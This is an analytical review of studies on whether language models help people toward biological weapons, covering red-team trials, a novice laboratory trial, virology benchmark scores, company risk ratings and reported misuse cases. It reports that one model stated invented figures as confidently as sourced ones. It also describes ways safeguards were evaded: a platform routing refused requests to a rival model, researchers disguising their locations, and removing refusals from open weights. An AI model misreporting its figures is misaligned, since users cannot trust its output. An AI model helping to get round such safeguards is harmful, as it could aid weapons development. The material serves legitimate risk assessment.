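In the RAND study, LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to searching the internet. Its gain of 0.12 points may therefore partly reflect a comparison between two groups that were both using internet search. LLM B refused less often, but its teams lost time getting round its safeguards and checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues said they had not tested any model without guardrails, so people who cite the study to show that uncensored models are harmless are applying it to models it did not cover.

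OpenAI's experts used a model without refusals, and they showed the largest gains in either 2024 study. But OpenAI did not give any experts the ordinary version, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from removing refusals. The students spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past refusals. A search for typical wording found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for the same problems, it found 28 responses with them in the student group and 17 in the expert group, a much smaller gap.

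Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from automated labelling of what participants wrote, so it may include people who had difficulty but did not mention it. The same analysis found model refusals in the responses of 22% of participants in the internet-only condition, who were not using a model, which suggests that the labels are unreliable. Many of the questions were about laboratory troubleshooting, which models rarely refuse to discuss. The finding shows that safeguards do little to stop people from getting help with questions like these, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when someone openly asks for a weapon. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human, two refused most or all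 of the prompts.

### What a written score leaves out

None of these scores is a probability of success. If RAND's judges rated one plan 3 and another 4, nobody would know how much more likely the second was to work, or whether it was more likely at all. Walsh noted that two plans could also get the same low score for different reasons, and that knowing the reasons would help people decide what to defend. In OpenAI's accuracy scoring, someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, so a little help at the beginning could raise a score a great deal.

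People with a chatbot may also score higher because they write more. OpenAI suspected this had raised completeness scores, since GPT-4 produces long, detailed text, while people using a search engine often find a detail and don't bother to record it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. A longer answer can influence graders even when they don't know who had a model.

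The largest omission from these studies is practical work, including all laboratory work. As in the earlier five-step example, a study that stops at the planning steps can greatly overstate uplift. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute how much a lack of practical skill protects the public, but a written test can't settle that question. A later trial put novices in a laboratory.

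Written tests could also miss some of the help a model gives. People working in a lab can describe unexpected results to a chatbot and ask what went wrong. The participants in these studies did no lab work, so they had no failed experiments to ask about.

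## The laboratory trial with novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting harmless versions of the steps that go into making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that 5.2% of the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. No earlier public trial had tested so many novices on practical biology for so long. But very few people in either group succeeded, which makes the comparison imprecise, and biosecurity researchers disagree about why the others failed.

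### How the trial worked

The participants were new to laboratory work but not typical members of the public. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. On a reasoning test with a population average of 100, they averaged about 115.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions. The team told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from an expert, and it blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group. Four people in that group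 admitted using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, and the team registered success at all three as its main outcome before participants started. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so passing all five did not involve making anything dangerous. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

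People in the model group could use any of the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got GPT-5 in August, when OpenAI released it, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Hong and colleagues do not describe removing the refusals that developers train into the models, but those refusals probably mattered little, since the tasks were harmless and nobody had any reason to mention a weapon. The trial therefore tests how much practical help a model gives when it doesn't refuse, but can't show whether an uncensored model would have helped more than a guarded one.

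The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Random assignment, advance registration and blind judging limit how much a funder's interests could have affected the result.

### Four people against five

The main result comes from the nine people who completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with models and five of the 76 without. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put that group ahead.

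The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models having cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or having multiplied it by about 2.6.

The team had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed, and chose a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder for both groups of participants than either set of figures implied, so the trial had much less statistical power than planned.

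A standard approximation shows how large an effect the trial could have missed. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without models, *p*₂ the rate with them, *p̄* the average of the two, and *n* the number of people in each group. To have 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be at least:

*p*₂ − *p*₁ = 1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*) + 0.842 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

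With *p*₁ at 6.6% and *n* at about 76, both sides come to roughly 0.135 when *p*₂ is 20%. Models would therefore have had to triple the success rate for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The exact test the team used is slightly stricter, so the increase would have had to be a little larger. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

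Hong and colleagues' own calculations gave similar results. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out effects large enough to matter in a real attack.

The trial is much better evidence against very large effects. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%. That range excludes the 27% that the forecasters expected. These people had some of the best models available, with the filters off, for 156 hours. In 2025, this access was clearly not enough for most novices to complete the work in eight weeks.

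### Results by task

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
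| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models passed the cell culture task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). It would not be significant after correcting for testing four tasks, and people who keep attending are no longer a purely random selection. But the model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so the models probably helped with this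 task.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after micropipetting into smaller steps. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, all except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the previous three, and the same people appear in every task. They still suggest that models helped people to get started and to get further before they failed.

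To get a more sensitive estimate, the team combined all five tasks in a single statistical model after the trial. They treated success on one task as partial evidence about the others and accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that people with AI succeed 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind as people without it (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

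This is probably the best single figure from the trial, although the team chose the method after learning how few people had succeeded. It supports "a modest benefit, probably" better than "no uplift" or "a 42% increase in risk".

The team estimates the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Cubing 1.42 would give nearly 3, which is not a valid estimate of that effect. One likely reason for the gap is that the same able people tended to pass several tasks. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, only about one person in the internet group would have completed all three, but five did. The team's estimate is above 1, even though the model group did slightly worse in the raw counts, because the calculation also uses evidence from tasks where that group did better.

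### Why good test scores did not carry over

Zhang and colleagues' written tests found a large gain for novices. The laboratory trial used some of the same models but estimated a much smaller gain. Active Site compares the problem to driving, where someone can memorise the manual and still drive badly.

Part of the explanation may be that experts write the test questions. They use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention. Hong and colleagues also found that many participants made limited use of the models. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. However, participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. More use alone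 would therefore probably not have helped much, though the trial was too small to rule this out.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In the cloning task, participants with models submitted their first request for supplies sooner than those without, but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

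Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. By the end, the group without models was more impressed by them than the group that had used them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. But he warned that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn to use the models and other developers may need months to build helpful tools around a new one.

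The trial also differed from a real attempt, and it is unclear whether the differences would make a model's help more or less important. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they couldn't study at home, ask a knowledgeable friend or carry on after eight weeks, as an attacker could. Righetti stresses that the trial covers only one threat, a novice who uses AI for laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It doesn't test whether AI would help a team of experts design something new.

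### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some readers took the low success rates as confirmation that biological weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, had been making the historical case for this view long before the trial.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that developing bioweapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a government or group spends. The book draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and handling, so working with them requires more specialised knowledge. A 2012 article by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, also titled *Barriers to bioweapons*, made the related point that even a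 programme with the right information and expertise may fail.

She applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The "narrative" is the claim that untrained people will soon be able to make biological weapons. She says people have repeated it about each new technology since the 1980s. Her main counterexample is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work with its staff. It took another three years to adapt the process to the plant, and five years in all to achieve production.

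According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, this happens because nobody can write down everything that makes an experiment work. Some of the knowledge consists of habits that a scientist may not be aware of, and a colleague learns them only by working alongside the scientist for a long time. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. A chatbot's written answer contains neither kind. She adds that an untrained person can't tell whether the answer is right, and that even a correct answer doesn't give them the skill to carry it out or adapt it to local conditions.

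SecureBio replied to this line of argument in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, objected that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimated how long a beginner needs for each:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
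| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that a lack of basic laboratory skill is not, because training material is widely available, people can become competent within weeks, and many protocols tolerate mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems.

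Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills when they have teachers, equipment and often several years, but they are weak evidence about somebody working alone. The 2025 trial is better evidence because nobody taught its participants, and it partly supports SecureBio. More than half of the internet group, using search engines and videos, succeeded at cell culture, which involves sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This is evidence against Olvera's argument in her essay *Tacit Knowledge* that such skills come from hands-on mentorship, at least for cell culture.

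But fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at virus production, which are both closer to the work that worries biosecurity experts. The trial's eight weeks were near the lower end of SecureBio's estimates of how long it takes to carry out a protocol, so the low rates don't refute those estimates. They show that people with basic competence at one task don't quickly become competent at a series of them.

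Much of the disagreement is about what kind of attack people have in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet example concerns a state producing a weapon at a dedicated plant, and she stresses that an agent becomes a weapon only after production at scale, stabilisation, testing and dissemination. Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route to causing harm, which they say requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, someone could cause great harm without the expert judgement that takes years to acquire.

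Even if expert judgement is necessary, models may be able to supply some of it. The Hindustan Times article reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology troubleshooting test where experts averaged 22%. AI could therefore help most with the skill that both sides consider hardest to learn. The trial gives little reason to assume that it already did so by 2025, when models with high scores on such tests gave novices a modest benefit at best.

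### A recount of the failures in cloning

If a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle, most people who failed should have had a workable plan and gone wrong while carrying it out. The original results for cloning seemed to show that. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way of joining them. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, 56 of them correctly by Hong and colleagues' count. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at a later step, most likely the bench work.

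SecureBio and RAND researchers went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported in November that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and that many then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded each person by what they had used in their final attempt.

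| Model group, cloning task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose correctly | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a workable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount changes the explanation for most of the failures. Forty-eight people requested materials and did not succeed. In the original count, 4 of them failed because of their choice of materials and 44 because of something later. In the recount, 31 had a wrong choice of materials or a wrong method in their final attempt, and only 17 failed with a plan that could have worked.

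This weakens the explanation that participants failed only because they lacked hands-on skill. They could choose the pieces of DNA at a computer, and anyone who chose the wrong ones would have failed however well they handled the equipment. A language model should also have been most useful on this kind of problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that these mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. They acknowledge that some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench anyway.

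However, the recount doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. One of her arguments is that novices can't recognise bad advice from an AI, and this appears to have been true of many participants. But the recount makes that barrier look less durable. Years of bench experience might have helped these people catch the models' errors, but a model that made fewer errors would also have helped them. There is no such shortcut to practical skill, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

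### Why 12 of 29 is not a measure of uplift

Twelve of the 29 people in the model group who chose well and requested materials succeeded, a rate of 41%. Hong and colleagues reported 16% for the whole model group, and the internet group's rate was 18%. The 41% doesn't show that models more than doubled the success rate, because the 18% includes people who chose badly or never requested materials.

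A fair comparison would need the same recount for the internet group, where 14 people succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 34 people in that group had used a workable choice and method. Their success rate at the bench would be 41%, the same as the model group's. If only 20 had, the rate would be 70%, and the model group would look worse. If 50 had, it would be 28%, and the model group would look better. The model group's counts are compatible with all three.

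Even a recount of both groups would not reliably measure uplift at the bench, because the trial assigned people to groups at random but who reached the later stage was not random. If models had helped weaker participants to choose correctly, for example, those participants might have lowered the model group's success rate at the bench, making the help look like harm. Random assignment does protect the original comparison, 12 of 77 against 14 of 76. The recount moves failures from one stage to another without changing those totals.

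### What newer models did with the same choice

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared newer models with the ones the participants had used. They report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make, recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them. The older models also performed much worse with poorly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. The researchers suggest that a future trial with better models could find greater uplift.

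As a rough estimate, if better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 29 people who got this far in 2025 were probably among the more capable, and the rest might have done worse at the bench. The estimate also covers only one task, and completing the core sequence would still require success at the other two.

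The newer models' correct answers show that one cause of failure in 2025 has become less common. But nobody has repeated the laboratory work with people using those models, so it isn't known what novices would do with the answers. Righetti wants researchers to run similar trials about every six months. The first trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory.

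## Whether older findings apply to newer models and skilled users

Developers have released better models since the 2025 laboratory trial, but people on both sides of the debate still rely on studies of older ones. Some treat Llama 2's output in 2023 as a sign of how dangerous its successors must be. Others cite RAND's experiment, which used 2023 chatbots and found no significant advantage, as if it applied to current models.

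A finding of uplift usually applies to later models too, because a more capable model will probably give people at least as much. A finding of no uplift suggests that weaker models gave none either, but a stronger model still might. RAND's result is therefore some evidence about chatbots up to the summer of 2023 and very little about those of late 2026.

The 2023 hackathon had no search-only group, so it produced no measure of uplift to extrapolate to newer models. The reply about future models holds only if they get better at helping with whatever made people fail. Newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that misled people in the laboratory trial, but better planning advice would not have helped those who had a workable plan and still failed.

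A newer model isn't always stronger. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its new Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was less sure about other users. It rated Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, as much more dangerous.

Anthropic has stopped relying on some of its older results. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, fell well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For today's models, the company writes, "we cannot make that same assurance". Withdrawing that assurance is a weaker claim than finding that the models are dangerous.

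### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known evidence of improvement comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in April 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

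Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on a virology test. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them, a result that shocked the test's developers, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. One developer, Jasper Götting, suggested that people call the knowledge tested "tacit" because they can't keep track of so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them, whereas a model can.

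The strict marking may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. On a question with six statements, someone with a 78% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, will get the whole question right about 23% of the time. With a 90% chance on each statement, that rises to about 53%, so a moderate advantage on each statement can more than double the score.

Anthropic and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model, give some of the later scores:

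| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With images | 50% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | With images | 47% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | With images | 57% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | With images | 56% | 22.1% |
| Beam (open-weight) | Text only | 52% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Text only | 56.4% | 21.1% |

Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than the older Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview, although an outside panel of Deloitte specialists found Mythos 5 more capable overall. Models have passed the experts' average on the test, but it no longer seems to capture all the differences that experts notice between models.

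Policy writers have used scores of this kind as evidence about terrorism. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, states that AI lowers barriers to bioterrorism, citing as partial evidence that some models without safeguards beat experts on virology tests. Such a score measures how well a model alone answers questions written by experts, and the laboratory trial later suggested that novices using a model gain only some of that ability. Reflection AI acknowledges that the test doesn't measure how much a model improves a person's performance in the laboratory.

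In a small trial by Reflection AI, 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored 50.5% on the text-only virology test. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but one person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

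Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It was also very small, and two successes among ten people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The person who scored 56 may matter most. Beam's lower average could also reflect its refusals, which Reflection AI does not mention removing. In a separate test, Beam declined 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 declined no more than 35.9%. An attacker could download Beam and train it to stop refusing.

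Most of the novices in the trial made no progress on the plan, even though they used models that outscore virologists, so a model's virology score is a poor guide to what a novice can do with it.

### How companies rate their own models

AI companies' danger ratings have become more serious since 2025, but some of them are precautions and others are closer to findings.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that requires these safeguards. Anthropic has since called this "a precautionary decision". Small trials with novices contributed to the decision, but it does not mean that Anthropic had measured that level of uplift.

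OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biological capability. It did the same for GPT-5 in August. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. If GPT-5.2 was still only on the cusp, OpenAI can't have found that its summer models could already give novices that help.

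Anthropic was more direct in its June 2026 statement about Mythos 5, writing that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support work towards weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A model can greatly help skilled people without enabling them to make a weapon that destructive.

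Several exercises informed this judgement, and most participants used a version of the model without its refusals:

- Seven chemists with PhDs planned an attack using the model, and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group. A control group of three can't give a precise estimate.
- Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe any team working without the model, and RAND's teams had been poor judges of how much a chatbot helped them.
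- Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist.

Anthropic takes the crop result to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If the kind of biologist had made no difference, general biologists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. But no teams worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been, and the time saved can only be estimated. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If they are even roughly right, the model saved skilled people a great deal of time.

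These results are better evidence than a test score because people used the model, but they come from few people and rely heavily on opinion. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a LessWrong post about the next model, Mythos 5.1, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but similarly objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. The post also reports finding no sign that Anthropic had let outsiders check the judgement. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same two ratings later in September 2026.

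Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in subjects such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 has fewer. The same underlying model would give very different transcripts in each form.

The companies also have an interest in how people read their ratings. A low rating makes a release easier to defend. A high rating can lead to restrictions that hurt sales, but it also advertises the model's ability to scientific customers, so publishing one isn't simply against the company's interest. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning to go public when it published its September report on misuse. These interests don't show that the ratings are wrong, but they are a good reason to want outside checks.

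### How soon people can download such a model

Anthropic can restrict Mythos 5 to approved users, but it can't stop others from releasing an equally capable model. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That figure covers general ability and may not hold for biology.

The gap looks similarly small on the virology test. By November 2026, GLM-5.2 had scored about as high on the text-only questions as Mythos 5 had in June on the version with images. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the experts' averages on them differ by only one point. The laboratory trial's results were published about eight months after it began. If a similar trial began when a closed model was released, a model with the same test scores could easily be available to download before the results were published.

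The same scores don't show that GLM-5.2 would help a team of biologists as much as Mythos 5 appeared to. Anthropic's conclusions depend mainly on long exercises with experts, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent for the leading open models. The International AI Safety Report's estimate that open models lag closed ones by less than a year is a safer guide for planning.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its rules means the model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. Beam could therefore be quite dangerous and still get this rating if those models were equally dangerous. The company filtered Beam's training data for sexual content and personal information, and plans filters for specific harms in future models. Removing Beam's refusals would therefore probably expose most of what it knows about biology.

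### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's September report describes five uses of Claude that could have supported the development of biological weapons. All five took place between December 2025 and August 2026 and involved working scientists. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

| Case | What the researcher wanted | What the safeguards did |
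|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Help over several weeks to plan research on adapting an animal virus to mammals | Left the researcher with only Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application on how some viruses evade immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
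| 4 | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of developing medicines | Largely allowed it |
| 5 | Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

In the second case, Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical. In the third, the newer Opus 5 wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. This suggests stronger models do more of a scientist's work. But Anthropic estimated the uplift by reading the exchanges, and the cases don't show how much the researchers could have done with a colleague's help or another company's model.

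The first case also shows that people can go elsewhere when a model refuses. The researchers' requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer built a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Research with a peaceful aim can begin with a dangerous substance, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from snake venom. The researchers had disguised their locations, but Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their regions, so they would have had to do that for harmless work too. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about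 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other details are harder to explain innocently, such as the researcher in the fifth case telling Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic says it takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers doing work with possible military uses want access to American models and routinely evade its controls to get it. It says it does not take them as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

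Headlines varied in how much of this uncertainty they kept. Volz's headline in the New York Times referred to "possible efforts to build biological weapons". McPhillips's CNN headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, was equally careful. Both still suggest that somebody may have been trying to build a weapon, whereas Anthropic said that the uses "could support" weapons development. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, presented the possibility as fact, though the article quotes the company's disclaimer about intent. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went furthest, reporting that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

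Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* mistakenly added "Iran-linked cases" to its headline. Those cases concerned surveillance, propaganda and military reconnaissance, and Anthropic did not name the countries in the biology cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* wrongly reported Anthropic as saying that the five cases provide evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use it for weapons. Anthropic had written that about evaluations, and it presented the cases as the real-world evidence that evaluations can't supply.

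The cases soon became part of the debate about regulation. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a member of Congress who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, as saying that the country relies on companies "to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Anthropic did act voluntarily, but it had not established that anyone was making a weapon.

### Novices and trained users

A trial with novices can miss most of the help a model gives trained people. Suppose an attack needs a workable plan and then successful laboratory work, and a model helps only with the plan. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that someone with a workable plan has a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory if they are a novice and an 80% chance if they are trained.

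| Situation | Chance of a workable plan, without and with the model | Chance of finishing, without and with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: novice | 40%, 80% | 2%, 4% | 2 points |
| A: trained person | 40%, 80% | 32%, 64% | 32 points |
| B: novice | 10%, 80% | 0.5%, 4% | 3.5 points |
| B: trained person | 90%, 95% | 72%, 76% | 4 points |

In situation A, both the novice and the trained person find planning difficult, while in situation B the trained person could already plan well. The trained person gains eight times as much in A as in B, but the difference between the two novice results is too small to detect in a trial the size of the laboratory trial. Novice results are therefore an unreliable guide to what trained people gain, and the reverse is also true. An uplift of 32 points among biologists would not show that novices gain nearly as much, because few novices could carry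 out the plan.

Evidence from recent models suggests that skilled users often benefit more. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. Testers reported that it stated figures with the same confidence whether it had found, estimated or invented them, and that the only way to tell which was to work the figures out again. A chemist can do that, but a novice probably can't. In biology, the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. Citing company tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, Transformer reported that models generally sped up experts but confused novices.

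The crop exercise suggests that a model can also narrow the gap between general and specialist biologists. These findings are compatible, because the general biologists all had PhDs and could check much of the model's output. Words like "novice" refer to very different people across studies. Reflection AI's novices had no scientific education, half of those in the laboratory trial came from the biological sciences, and Anthropic's "non-expert" teams each included a biologist with a PhD. Anyone who applies Anthropic's "non-expert" result to the general public is claiming much more than the exercise supports.

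A filter that works well against the novices in trials may likewise do little to stop a professional who asks for help with a grant. Anthropic designed its biology filter to keep novices from known weapons, which is why it let through most of the toxin research.

The total danger also depends on how many novices and trained people try. In situation A, novices would add more successes only if they outnumbered trained people by more than 16 to 1. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. But American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, and attacks remain extremely rare, so very few people with the skills seem to want to carry one out.

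### Predictions that events could test

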